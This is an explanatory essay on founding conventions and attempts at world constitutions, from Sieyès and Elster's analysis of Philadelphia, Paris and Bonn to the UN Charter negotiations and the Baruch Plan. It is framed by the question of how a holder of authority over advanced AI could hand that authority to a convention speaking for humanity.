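# Global constituent assemblies and the attempts to write a world constitution

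## What a founding convention for the world would be

A founding convention is a temporary body convened to write the basic rules of a new political authority. Most modern constitutions came out of one. Since the 1930s, campaigners have tried to do the same for the whole world by calling a convention, writing a constitution and getting it ratified. None has founded a working world government, though states have created several narrower world bodies by treaty. Advanced AI raises a new question for this project. If one state, company or coalition came to control the most capable AI systems, or managed to enforce a halt on their development, could it hand that authority to a convention speaking for humanity, in a way that everyone else had good reason to believe?

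It is far from certain that anyone will ever be in a position to govern the world, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies preparation for advanced AI, describes how it could happen. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do) has to decide whose instructions the systems will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. An intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, might follow and could give the project such a lead that nobody outside it could stop it from dominating the world. The project would then be a world government in fact, whatever its legal form. It would also decide whether to give the power back, for instance by handing the systems to political leaders.

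Forethought says all this depends on how fast, how long and how concentrated the explosion turns out to be, and admits that nobody knows. It thinks a private company is the least likely candidate, because the company's government has soldiers and can step in.

The holder is the state, company or coalition in that position, and the handover is the transfer of its authority to another body. Authority over advanced AI is the power to permit, forbid and inspect the development of systems above a set level of capability. A coalition that enforced a halt would also be a holder, even if it had built nothing, since it would decide who could start again and when.

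### Convention, conference, parliament and citizens' assembly

Denmark provides a clear example of a founding convention. In 1848, as absolute monarchy was ending there, King Frederick VII called an assembly to write a constitution. Voters elected 114 members, the king appointed 38, and ministers took the remaining seats. The assembly first met on 23 October 1848 and approved its text on 25 May 1849, and the king signed it on 5 June. Because the text was the constitution of a state, this convention was also a constituent assembly. The king was both its convener, the person who decides that a convention will meet and sets its terms, and its ratifier, the person who must approve the text before it takes effect. Often these are different people, and much of the history of conventions consists of quarrels between them and the members.

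A diplomatic conference has delegates, committees, drafts and a closing ceremony, as a founding convention does, but it produces a treaty, which in general binds only the states that accept it. The delegates who negotiated the Charter of the United Nations at San Francisco in 1945 spoke for governments and took instructions from them. The terms are easy to confuse because diplomats also use "convention" for the treaty itself, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

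A parliament, unlike a constituent assembly, is permanent. The Danish constitution of 1849, for example, created a two-chamber parliament, the Rigsdag, which passed ordinary laws under rules that others had written. The two bodies are kept separate because people who write the rules for an office they expect to hold have a motive to make it powerful. Members of the French assembly that wrote the constitution of 1791 anticipated this suspicion and barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature. But the separation often fails in practice. India's Constituent Assembly, for example, was also the country's parliament from independence in August 1947.

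A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery (sortition), who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually adjust the lottery so that the group mirrors the population in traits such as age, sex and region. France held a citizens' assembly on climate policy in 2019 and 2020 but called it the Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its 150 members heard experts and proposed measures, and the president and parliament then chose which to adopt.

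Sortition is a way of filling seats, so a convener could use it to choose the members of a founding convention that has real power, and some proposals for global assemblies point that way. The Danish body was a founding convention because its text became the law under which politicians worked, whereas the French body, whose text went to politicians as advice, was a citizens' assembly.

### Sovereignty, federation and ratification

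Sovereignty is final authority over a territory and the people in it. A sovereign state may sign agreements and take advice, but it does not accept that anyone else has the right to overrule it at home. A world body could therefore forbid a national AI programme only if states gave up some of their sovereignty or the body had enough force to take it.

A federation is the usual design for states that give up only part of their sovereignty. Its constitution divides the powers of government between a central authority and the member states, and each governs directly within its share. In a confederation, the members stay sovereign, can sometimes leave, and let the common body act mainly through them. In AI regulation, for example, federal inspectors could enter a data centre on their own warrant, while confederal inspectors would have to ask the national government for access. World federalism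 is the view that a world government should hold limited powers under a federal constitution, with states keeping the rest.

Ratification is the approval that turns a draft into law. For a treaty, each state ratifies separately. For a constitution, the ratifier is usually a parliament, a set of specially elected assemblies or the voters in a referendum, and a successful vote also binds the people who voted no. Ratifiers sometimes refuse, as French voters did in 1946, when a new assembly had to write another draft. The possibility of refusal also affects the drafting, because members who want their text to survive have to guess what the ratifier will accept.

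### Constituent power without a world people

The standard justification for a convention's right to write the basic rules is constituent power, the claimed right of a people to make its own constitution, prior to any existing law. Emmanuel Sieyès, a French clergyman and political writer, gave the idea its classic form just before the revolution of 1789.

Sieyès called parliaments, courts and kings constituted powers because they get their powers from a constitution. He argued that none of them can settle a dispute over the constitution itself, because each would be judging its own case. The right to settle it must therefore belong to something that exists before the constitution, which for Sieyès was the nation. Since a nation of 26 million cannot meet in one place, he argued, it sends special representatives with a single task and a limited term, and the old rules do not bind them because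 they stand in for the nation.

Sieyès thought it hardly worth asking who may call the delegates together. In an emergency, he argued, anyone who can tell the nation of the need and name a meeting place may do so, and the government is just the best placed. He could treat the question lightly because France already existed and he could locate the nation in its 40,000 parishes.

The world's roughly eight billion people have never elected anyone together, obeyed one legislature or approved a common text. Sieyès described a nation as a body of associates living under a common law and represented by the same legislature, and by that description humanity is not a nation. Each possible convener of a world convention also has a defect. The United Nations is a constituted power, with limits that its member states wrote. A group of governments can speak at most for its own citizens. A private committee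 can send out invitations but cannot show that anyone asked it to. A world election would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to decide to hold it, settle who votes, and divide the seats among countries as different in size as India and Iceland before the world's people had authorised anybody to do anything.

Political theorists disagree about how serious this problem is. Niesen, in *International Constituent Power*, argues that if constituent power is the only thing that makes a democratic state legitimate, then international law-making, which has no such source, has a legitimacy problem. Krisch (2016), in *Pouvoir constituant and pouvoir irritant in the postnational order*, argues that constituent power appeals because it offers a fresh start, but that the institutions and societies of today's global order are badly suited to one. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global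 Democracy?*, separates four things the slogan in her title might mean (*demos* is Greek for a people as a political body) and finds that none of them defeats global democracy as an ideal. That result seems useful but limited here, because the ideal can be sound even if nobody is yet entitled to call a convention.

Deciding who belongs to the people gets easier at world scale. Democratic theorists have long argued about this question and have produced two rival tests. One gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects, an idea that goes back to a maxim of Roman private law that what touches all must be approved by all. The other gives a say to everyone who has to obey. For a national law, the two tests can pick out quite different groups. For an authority that could forbid AI development anywhere, they pick out nearly the same group, which is everyone alive. Forethought points out that even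 this leaves out most of the beings who matter morally, since most of them are not born yet. Both tests identify who is entitled to a voice, but they don't explain how eight billion people would begin to act.

A more hopeful reply is that a people forms by acting. The idea behind constituent power is older than the territorial state, and medieval lawyers used it to defend the right of free cities to govern themselves. On this reading, a people's members must depend on one another in lasting ways, and enough of them must know this and therefore want common rules. Someone then starts to act in the group's name, and the group either gradually forms around that claim or ignores it. Global dependence is easy to show for the climate, and would be for advanced AI, but shared awareness of it is much weaker. Anyone can claim to speak for humanity, so the people the claim is meant to cover must remain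 able to challenge it.

If that is right, most of a first assembly's authority would have to come afterwards, through ratification and people going along with the result. The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on this idea in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* when she notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women entirely and that later generations corrected them instead of voiding them. Her point is fair, but it draws on constitutions that lasted, most of which were backed by a state with courts and police while acceptance grew. A world constitution would probably have to gain acceptance without that help.

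### Three jobs a convention could have

People who propose a global convention on AI can mean one that holds the authority itself, one that writes the rules of the body that will hold it, or one that approves or rejects a design that others have made.

A convention that held the authority would have to decide which AI systems developers may build and send inspectors to check. That work never ends, so the convention would have to keep sitting and would turn into a parliament or a government that nobody had designed as one. The French assembly of 1789 had a similar problem. It governed the country while drafting a constitution, and current business kept interrupting the drafting, which took more than two years.

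A founding convention's classic task is to write the rules. It would decide who sits on the new authority, what the authority may forbid, how its inspections work and how to remove its officers, and then disband. The holder keeps its power until the text takes effect, so the time between the first meeting and the handover matters a great deal. Denmark's assembly took about seven months, and India's took almost three years.

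Approving a design takes much less time than drafting one and requires less expertise from the members. A holder, a group of governments or an expert commission writes the text, and the convention votes on it. Landemore proposes something similar, a global citizens' assembly that could "ratify, amend or supersede" drafts from earlier rounds of online consultation, though the power to amend would give it some role in drafting. The final text would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, so a vote in favour would not by itself transfer control of any AI system from one body to another. A convention that does have the final say also needs a rule for what happens if it rejects a design. If rejection leaves everything with the holder, members may feel obliged to accept a poor design.

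### The main attempts

The relevant attempts range from a peace campaign in the 1930s to proposals made in 2026. Founders have tried conventions, conferences and citizens' assemblies, so the list includes all three.

- 1937: Rosika Schwimmer and Lola Maverick Lloyd, two pacifists and feminists, found the Campaign for World Government, which asks for a world constitutional convention.
- 1945: Delegates of fifty governments agree on the United Nations Charter at San Francisco.
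- 1948: A committee led by Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago publishes a draft world constitution.
- 1950 to 1951: World federalists hold a Peoples' World Convention in Geneva.
- 1968: More than 200 people from 27 countries meet at Interlaken, in Switzerland, and Wolfach, in West Germany, and begin drafting a constitution for a world federation.
- 1977: A second session, at Innsbruck in Austria, adopts the text as the Constitution for the Federation of Earth. Later sessions amend it in 1978–79 and 1991.
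- 1982: Governments adopt a treaty that provides for an international authority over mining of the deep seabed.
- 1998: Governments adopt the treaty that founds the International Criminal Court.
- 2001 to 2005: A European convention drafts a constitution for the European Union, and French and Dutch voters reject it.
- 2021: Organisers draw about a hundred people by lot from around the world for a Global Assembly on the climate.
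- 2026: The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States pause frontier AI development for a month when an intelligence explosion begins and call an international convention. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists the proposal under 26 January.

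## How constitution-making assemblies are bound, from Philadelphia in 1787 to Bonn in 1949

People who call a founding convention give up some control by doing so, and they have usually tried to keep as much as they could. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster did the most to turn the history of those efforts into a theory. When he began, he could find no book or article that explained constitution-making in general. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) offered what he admitted was a sketchy first attempt, and scholars still use its vocabulary.

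An assembly rarely creates itself. Someone convenes it, and someone, often not the convener, chooses the delegates. Both usually try to tell the assembly what to do. Upstream constraints are the limits they place on it before it starts to deliberate. Downstream constraints come from the need to have the text ratified, and they affect members while they are still drafting. Most modern assemblies have had few constraints of either kind, so Elster concentrated on three that had clear ones.

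| | Philadelphia, 1787 | Versailles and Paris, 1789–91 | Bonn, 1948–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Continental Congress | King Louis XVI | American, British and French occupying powers |
| Who chose the delegates | State legislatures | The three estates: clergy, nobility and commoners | State parliaments, with seats in proportion to population |
| Main upstream constraints | Propose changes to the existing agreement among the states | Vote by estate, and give the king an absolute veto over laws | Leave most powers with the states |
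| Downstream constraint | Approval by the states | The king's claim to veto the constitution itself | Approval by the military governors, then a referendum |

Elster concedes that upstream and downstream constraints overlap, because the convener usually sets the ratification rule as well. An assembly willing to disobey its convener can therefore ignore that rule too, which removes the check on its other breaches.

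He also thinks the idea of an external constraint is misleading here, because "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint." Most instructions to an assembly are only requests. They change what happens only if the members would suffer for disobeying them, and that depends on who has the troops, the money or the votes once the assembly is sitting.

### Philadelphia and its instructions

The Continental Congress had asked for amendments to the Articles of Confederation, under which the thirteen American states had co-operated since 1781. An amendment needed the consent of Congress and of all thirteen state legislatures. The delegates in Philadelphia broke these terms by writing an entirely new constitution, asking for ratification by special state conventions instead of the legislatures, and declaring that nine states would be enough to bring it into force.

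Each breach made the others more useful. The new federal government would take powers from the state legislatures, so they were likely to resist it, and under unanimity any one of them could have blocked it. Rhode Island had blocked a proposed federal import duty that way in 1782, and it sent no delegates to Philadelphia.

Some instructions were more effective. Delaware's legislature told its delegates to insist on equal votes for every state, and Elster notes that the delegates had asked for this order. A delegate bound by such an order can refuse to compromise without looking stubborn. The small states ended up with equal votes in the Senate, though not in the House of Representatives.

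The downstream constraint also survived in part. The framers changed who would speak for the states and how many had to agree, but they still needed most of the states and could not ignore their interests. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* contrasts this with France in 1958. Charles de Gaulle had set out nearly all the principles of his constitution in a speech twelve years earlier, and the assembly that helped him prepare the text could only advise. Nothing suggests that the coming referendum limited what he wrote.

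Congress could have withheld the Philadelphia text from the states, but sent it on without recommending it. Legislatures that stood to lose power then called the conventions that would approve it. Elster says little about this, but the framers could ignore their instructions partly because Congress and the legislatures, which had issued those instructions, did not enforce them.

### Nine states or thirteen

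Simple arithmetic shows how much the new ratification rule was worth. Suppose that each of the thirteen states ratifies with probability 0.9, and that no state's decision affects another's. The chance that all thirteen ratify is 0.9 multiplied by itself thirteen times, or about 25%. At least nine ratify if there are no more than four refusals, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{13}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{13-k}\approx 0.99$$

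A text that each state would very probably accept has a one in four chance of passing under the old rule of unanimity and is nearly certain to pass under the new rule. For a 90% chance under unanimity, the framers would have needed each state to be more than 99% likely to accept.

The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that states decide independently. In practice, their decisions tend to move together because they share newspapers, economic conditions and famous supporters. If the public mood is equally likely to be good or poor, and each state ratifies with probability 0.99 in a good mood and 0.81 in a poor one, the average is still 0.9. But the chance of unanimity rises to about 47%, and the chance that at least nine ratify falls to about 96%. If all the states always made the same decision, both rules would give a 90% chance of ratification, and the framers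 would have gained nothing by changing the rule.

The states also decided one after another, and the ratification rule changed the choice they faced. Under unanimity, any state could block the constitution and so demand concessions in return for its consent. Under the rule of nine, once nine states had ratified, the rest could only join the new union or stay outside it. New Hampshire was the ninth to ratify, in June 1788. Virginia and New York followed within five weeks, by 89 votes to 79 and 30 to 27. North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed out until November 1789 and May 1790, when the new government was already at work.

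The nine-state rule counted every state equally, but a union of nine without Virginia and New York might still have failed, because it would have lacked the most populous state and its territory would have been divided. The framers' constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it, so the consent of nine did not bind those that refused.

### Paris and the king's veto

Louis XVI called the Estates-General, an old assembly of clergy, nobility and commoners, because he needed money. He had agreed to give the commoners as many delegates as the other two estates combined, but this helped them only if all the delegates voted in one body. If each estate had one vote, the clergy and nobility could outvote them two to one. Many delegates had orders from their constituents to vote by estate and to give the king an absolute veto. The assembly rejected both demands. Sieyès, the theorist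 of constituent power, argued that nobody could learn the nation's will from the lists of wishes that delegates had brought from home, because the delegates first had to hear one another and be ready to change their minds.

Formally, the king still had to ratify the constitution. He claimed the right to veto it and was certain to do so unless it gave him a veto over laws, yet the assembly gave him only a power to delay them. Elster attributes his weakness to events outside the hall. In early July 1789 the king had brought more troops close to Versailles, where the assembly was sitting. When the delegates asked him to remove them, he said the troops were there to control Paris and offered to move the assembly to a town farther away. The delegates declined because they would have lost their main protection, the Paris crowds. The next day the Bastille fell, and the king agreed to send the troops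 away. He accepted the finished constitution in September 1791, three months after a failed attempt to flee.

The assembly had escaped its convener's control by relying on the crowds, but the crowds then constrained it too. Radical delegates insisted on votes by roll call, and people passed lists of the radicals' opponents around Paris. Proposals for an absolute veto and a second legislative chamber failed partly because members feared those lists.

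### Why conveners tend to lose

Elster compares the convener and the assembly to a kingmaker and a king, and in his three cases the assembly mostly prevailed. He finds this unsurprising for Philadelphia and Paris. People call a constituent assembly because the existing regime has failed in some way, so its members have little reason to respect that regime's instructions. Twenty years later, in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, Elster (2015) made the broader claim that conveners and those who select delegates "rarely succeed" in imposing their preferences.

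This explains well why members would want to disobey, but it explains less well why they succeed. Congress had almost no means of coercion in 1787, and Louis XVI could not rely on his army. Where rulers did have reliable troops, assemblies have lost. The German assembly of 1848 at Frankfurt offered a crown to the king of Prussia, who refused it, and soldiers broke up what remained of the assembly the following year. Elster notes that counter-revolutionary governments soon replaced many of the constitutions of 1848. He limits his survey to Europe and North America because he thought he knew too little about the rest of the world, so he leaves out cases such as South Africa, where a court enforced limits on a constituent assembly in the 1990s.

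### Bonn: a convener with armies in the country

West Germany looks like the hardest case for Elster, since the three conveners had occupied the country and could have sent the members home. He says the Germans still won much of what they wanted. A Communist coup in Prague in February 1948 had made the Western powers anxious for a stable German ally, and the Germans argued that a weak central government and a referendum campaign would both help the Communists. They also exploited divisions among the Allies. Birke (1995), in *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution*, covers these events in far more detail from British government files, and is a good test of Elster's account.

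The first concessions came before the assembly met. On 1 July 1948 the military governors told the heads of the state governments to convene a constituent assembly. *The "Koblenz Decisions" of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948), published by German History in Documents and Images, records that the state leaders agreed in principle but asked for a "parliamentary council" that would write a "basic law". They chose these terms to show that the new state was provisional, and the Allies accepted them.

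Some of the upstream constraints were secret. In May 1948 the three governments had given the governors a letter of advice, which the Germans had not seen, calling for a strict division of taxing powers between the centre and the states. Lucius Clay, the American governor, admitted that nobody had properly told the Germans what the Allies had agreed on this point. In October Allied liaison officers gave the council's deputy president a statement of the limits they wanted on federal taxing and spending. The council's president, Konrad Adenauer, later complained that he had only recently found out about it. On 22 November, when the draft had already reached the council's main committee, the Allies sent him a formal note setting out their demands. The committee treated the note as commentary and, with only the Communist member against, resolved to go on working as representatives of the German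 people. A British liaison officer reported that most members believed the Allies needed a West German government too badly to reject any text the council produced.

The members were largely right about that. In February 1949 the main parties reached a compromise and submitted it. Clay and his French colleague, Pierre Koenig, thought it gave the central government far too much power over finance. On 2 March the governors handed over a list of changes, but they said in their statement, *Amendments to the Basic Law Proposed by the Three Military Governors*, that they were prepared to overlook some departures from their November note. A committee of the council then sent back proposals that changed almost nothing on the disputed points.

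By then the conveners were quarrelling. The British governor, Brian Robertson, had warned that if the Allies amended the text themselves, it would look like dictation, and he refused to join in further pressure. A British Cabinet (1949) paper described the French and Americans as backing the Christian Democrats on finance and the British as backing the Social Democrats. Birke thinks Britain did not simply favour the Social Democrats but mostly wanted to keep them in the compromise. Either way, a German party that disliked an Allied demand could expect sympathy from at least one Ally.

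In Washington on 8 April the three foreign ministers agreed to accept a text that did not follow the governors' requirements closely. The French government now cared more about the Atlantic alliance than about keeping Germany weak. Clay held the ministers' message back for two weeks. Robertson meanwhile hinted at its contents to two Social Democrats, and on 20 April their party leadership rejected the Allied demands with a show of defiance that carried little risk. The Allies and the Germans settled on 25 April. The Germans kept payments from richer to poorer states, which the governors had rejected in March. Robertson reported that, because of translation difficulties, the Germans were slow to notice they were getting what they wanted. The council passed the Basic Law on 8 May by 53 votes to 12.

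The Germans who insisted on ratification by the state parliaments had Robertson, one of the three conveners, on their side, which complicates Elster's treatment of the referendum outcome as a case of successful resistance. The governors had said in March that they would prefer a popular vote, but they invited the council's view. Robertson privately thought a referendum would be a disaster, since the yes votes might amount to only 60% of the electorate. The Allies also demanded and got a second chamber representing the states, but a leading Social Democrat and the premier of Bavaria had already agreed on one in October, four weeks before the November note, so its presence is weak evidence of the demand's force.

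Some constraints did hold. The Allies allowed Berlin's delegates to attend only as observers. The *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949), which approved the Basic Law on 12 May, again denied Berlin a vote in the federal parliament, froze nearly all the state boundaries, suspended certain federal police powers and reserved wider powers for the governors. The three governors agreed on these matters and could enforce their decision without the council's help.

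So the German case supports Elster, with a qualification. The Allies' armies did little to help them get the text they wanted, because they also wanted German politicians to defend the new state as their own work, and a dictated text would have made that impossible. The armies still let the Allies reserve powers for themselves. Birke uses only British files and says that his view is partial, and British officials had good reason to present themselves as the sensible ones. But the dates and final terms don't depend on those officials' opinions, and they are consistent with the Allies being divided and in a hurry.

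### Interest, passion and reason

What an assembly does depends on both its constraints and its members' motives, which Elster sorts into interest, passion and reason.

Framers may act on personal, group or institutional interests. Personal interests usually have a small effect, although Elster notes that the Czech framers of 1992 gave themselves immunity broad enough to escape traffic penalties. Group interests have a larger effect. Big parties favour majority voting and small parties favour proportional representation, while small states want equal seats and large states want seats by population. Institutional interest appears when a body involved in the process writes itself a powerful role. Elster tested this on Eastern Europe after 1989, where sitting parliaments wrote the constitutions. As he expected, they mostly kept presidents weak and made it easy for parliament to amend the text.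 But several also created strong constitutional courts, which had no representatives in the drafting, and he counts this against his hypothesis.

Passion covers sudden emotions, such as fear, and lasting ones, such as ethnic hatred. An old defence of constitutions compares them to a promise that a sober man makes to restrain himself when drunk, but Elster doubts that framers are free of passion themselves. In Bulgaria in 1990–91 the ethnic majority controlled the drafting and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in the region, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking minority. Vanity is also a passion, and the delegates in Philadelphia met in secret so that they could change their minds without embarrassment, as some did. Elster found no publicly admitted change of opinion in the records of the French assembly, though he says he may have missed one in over twenty thousand pages.

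Reason, in his sense, is an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. Members sometimes act on it against their own interest. Václav Havel, the dissident who became president of Czechoslovakia, could have swept the country's first free elections in 1990 under majority voting. But he chose a proportional system so that his former Communist enemies would have seats in the constituent assembly. This worked against him, because many of the Slovak Communists then obstructed the assembly's work.

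Having to argue impartially can also restrain people who aren't impartial. In public, a speaker rarely defends a rule by saying it would help his party, so he appeals to a principle instead. Elster points out that he is then stuck with the principle when it later works against him. He may also have to ask for a little less than his group would like, because an argument that fits the group's interest too neatly is unconvincing. Secret debate removes this pressure. In Philadelphia, it improved discussion but also led to harder bargaining, including threats by slave states to leave unless the constitution protected slavery.

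### Constitutions follow crises

Framers almost always write constitutions after a crisis. Elster lists economic and social crisis, revolution, the collapse or feared collapse of a regime, defeat in war, postwar reconstruction, the founding of a new state and liberation from colonial rule. Sweden's constitution of 1974 is the clearest exception he gives. Crises spread from one country to the next or have a common cause, so constitutions come in waves, and he counts at least seven since the 1780s.

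A constitution should last for generations, so the people writing it ought to be calm and look beyond their own interests, but they generally meet when people are frightened and angry. Threats of force from outside the assembly also affect the bargaining. Even in Philadelphia, a delegate from Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally, and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. Yet without a crisis there may be no agreement. Attempts to write new constitutions stalled in Canada after 1982 and in Poland after 1992 because nothing forced the parties to settle. A convener who waits for calm may therefore never get a constitution, but one who acts in an emergency has to expect frightened and angry delegates.

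### Elster's advice on designing an assembly

Elster drew practical conclusions from all this in 1995, some of them tentative:

- A specially convened assembly should write the constitution, and ordinary legislatures should neither draft it nor have the main say in ratifying it.
- Committees should meet in private and the full assembly in public, as happened in Spain in 1978. Total secrecy encourages deals between interests, and full publicity encourages grandstanding.
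- Voters should elect the assembly by proportional representation, and it should have a single chamber.
- It should meet away from the capital and other large cities, with no troops nearby.
- Experts should have a small role, because lawyers tend to resist the deliberately vague wording that agreement may require.
- It should have a deadline, so that no group can win by stalling.
- If there is time, the constitution should take effect only some time after its adoption, to reduce the influence of short-term and partisan motives.

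His own cases show problems with the list. He concedes that a crisis rarely leaves time for a delay. The deadline is no more reliable, since the Allies expected the council in Bonn to finish in eight to ten weeks and it took more than eight months.

His later work is more cautious. *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* no longer treats passion as purely harmful, because a frightened assembly may also rise to the occasion and break with the past. Nor does it propose excluding interest altogether. When French speakers and English speakers in one country want different things, there may be no public interest that could override a fair bargain between them. The paper adds ordinary errors of judgement to the things that can go wrong and lists fourteen features a designer could set, from the number of delegates to whether they may read out written speeches.

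Assembly size shows why he hesitates to recommend much. A larger assembly contains more knowledge, but each member has less reason to prepare, because a single vote counts for less. He can't say which effect is stronger at a given size. He writes that the historical evidence is mostly anecdotal, and that it can show how a rule might work but not its net effect. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount reach a similar view in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* They suspect that the rules for writing and ratifying a constitution have consequences, but say that nobody can yet state with authority what they are.

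Elster addresses his advice to an imaginary designer with unlimited power, but he also says that real assemblies believe themselves omnipotent once they exist. A real convener therefore has most influence over whatever is hard to undo after the first session, above all how voters choose the delegates and how many there are. The convener can also fix the meeting place, at least where the police co-operate. During Ecuador's constituent process of 2007–08, the framers worked in a small village, and visitors needed a special permit to get past the roadblocks. The members control the rules on secrecy, speeches and deadlines as soon as they convene.

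## The United Nations Charter as a founding document, 1945 to 2026

The governments that called the San Francisco conference of 1945 got nearly everything they wanted from it, an exception to Elster's finding that conveners tend to lose control of their assemblies. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, but it also set out the basic rules of a permanent organisation, and one part of that organisation, the Security Council, can give orders to every member state. The Council had eleven members at first and now has fifteen. The United States, Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991), Britain, France and China are permanent members, and each can veto any decision that is not procedural. The great powers would not have joined without the veto.

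### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave a veto to nearly every member. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. The United States never joined, partly because senators feared that the League could oblige the country to fight for other states' borders. American planners concluded that fewer states should have a veto in the new organization, but that the United States had to be one of them or the Senate would reject membership again.

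The State Department began planning in 1939 under Leo Pasvolsky. According to *Research note on the UN Charter* by van der Merwe and Hadshar, one of its committees met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By the end of that year the draft had a small council for security, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. On the use of force, it offered a choice between a three-quarters majority and unanimity among four permanent members. Either way, a state would have to abstain from voting on its own disputes.

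The great powers disagreed over whether a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action in a dispute to which it was a party. From August to October 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, to agree on a common draft. The Soviet delegation insisted on keeping the veto in such disputes. James finds this understandable, since the Soviet Union would enter the Council without friends, while the United States and Britain could expect most members to vote with them. The League had also expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, and Stalin had not forgotten it. The four governments published their proposals with a note that they were still considering how the Council would vote.

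Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement of a dispute involving that member, but it can veto sanctions or force against itself. *The Making of the United Nations* describes the formula as an American compromise that the Soviet Union had earlier rejected. By then Roosevelt had his own doubts about abstention. In January he had worried aloud about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the Americans had no vote.

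The leaders of all four powers wanted a veto and disagreed only about abstention. James uses evidence like this to argue against the common belief that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Americans.

### What the smaller states could change

Fifty governments sent delegates to San Francisco. Each delegation had one vote. Every part of the Charter needed a two-thirds majority, according to the United Nations' own account, *The San Francisco Conference*. Under the formal rules, the smaller states could have outvoted the great powers on everything.

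The smaller states concentrated on the veto. Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, accepted one over military action, because the great powers would have to do the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match." On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsoring governments 23 questions about how the veto would work. One was who would decide whether a matter was procedural and therefore free of the veto. The sponsors answered that the veto would apply to that decision too.

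The smaller states did win on whether a veto could block discussion. On 1 June the Soviet Union announced that the Council could not discuss a dispute unless the permanent members were unanimous. Harry Hopkins, an American envoy whom Stalin trusted, was in Moscow to talk about Poland and raised the matter with him on 6 June. Stalin behaved as if he had never heard of it, called it insignificant and gave way. The other delegations succeeded because the United States wanted the same thing.

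The Americans refused to compromise on the veto itself. Senator Tom Connally, one of their delegates, told the committee that its members could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped his copy of the draft to pieces. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

The smaller states had enough votes to defeat the veto but chose not to. The two-thirds rule counted only delegations that voted for or against, so if all 15 abstainers had voted no, the 30 votes in favour would have been about 64% of the total. Defeating the veto would have achieved nothing, because the Charter could take effect only when all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. President Truman later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the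 Senate." The Senate approved the Charter, with the veto included, by 89 to 2.

The sponsors controlled the conference mainly from what Elster calls upstream. They chose whom to invite, wrote the draft and settled the hardest question among themselves before the other delegates arrived. American intelligence was also reading other delegations' cables. Earlier conveners had taken similar precautions and lost. These conveners, however, were also members of the conference, would later ratify its text, and could manage without an agreement. Connally said openly that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it." Small states had no comparable alternative, and they preferred a flawed organisation that included the great powers to a fair one that did not.

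Delegates had more success where the great powers had to give up little. They widened the powers of the General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, and added chapters on colonies and on territories under UN supervision. Latin American governments, which wanted to protect their own defence arrangements, pressed for the article on collective self-defence. Campaigning groups that attended as consultants won a mention of education, a commission on human rights and a formal link between the UN and private organisations. The State Department had selected these groups because they sympathised with its plans, and left out supporters of world government.

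Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was almost inevitable. Despite his title, James largely agrees, saying the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes. But who else got one could easily have been different. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and Britain and the United States had to persuade it to. France then stopped leading the smaller states' resistance.

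### Whether the United States wrote the Charter

MacAskill, who uses the San Francisco conference as a partial model for a convention on AI, claims in his proposal for Forethought that the United States wrote almost all of the Charter. Considerable evidence supports him. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state until late 1944, recalled that the Dumbarton Oaks proposals included every essential point of the American draft. According to American accounts, the other governments had sent little more than general thoughts.

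Van der Merwe and Hadshar give a reason to distrust accounts that mainly credit the Americans. Research in British files suggests that British officials repeatedly let the Americans take the credit because the Senate would more readily accept a Charter that looked American. The British, above all Gladwyn Jebb and the historian Charles Webster, had done serious drafting themselves. The note is based on only 20 hours of work, mostly with two books, and no specialist has reviewed it, but it is consistent with the rest of the record. Soviet objections shaped the voting rule, several chapters date from the San Francisco conference, and even the preamble began as a draft by Jan Smuts of South Africa, which the American delegate Virginia Gildersleeve reworked.

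The United States seems to have written most of the draft Charter, with substantial British help, and nothing could pass without its consent. Although it was the strongest country in the world, it had to accept a Soviet veto at San Francisco to get the Soviet Union's agreement, and the Soviet Union used that veto for decades.

### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of signing the Charter, the United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up part of its Security Council veto. The delegates at San Francisco had not known about the atomic bomb, which the Americans dropped on Hiroshima six weeks after the signing. In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada, to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as the American representative, presented the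 first official proposal to put a dangerous technology under a world authority.

Baruch built on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Its advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspecting national nuclear industries would never be enough. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owners intended. The advisers proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous facilities itself, from the uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. An inspector who found a government running such a plant would then know that it was breaking the rules.

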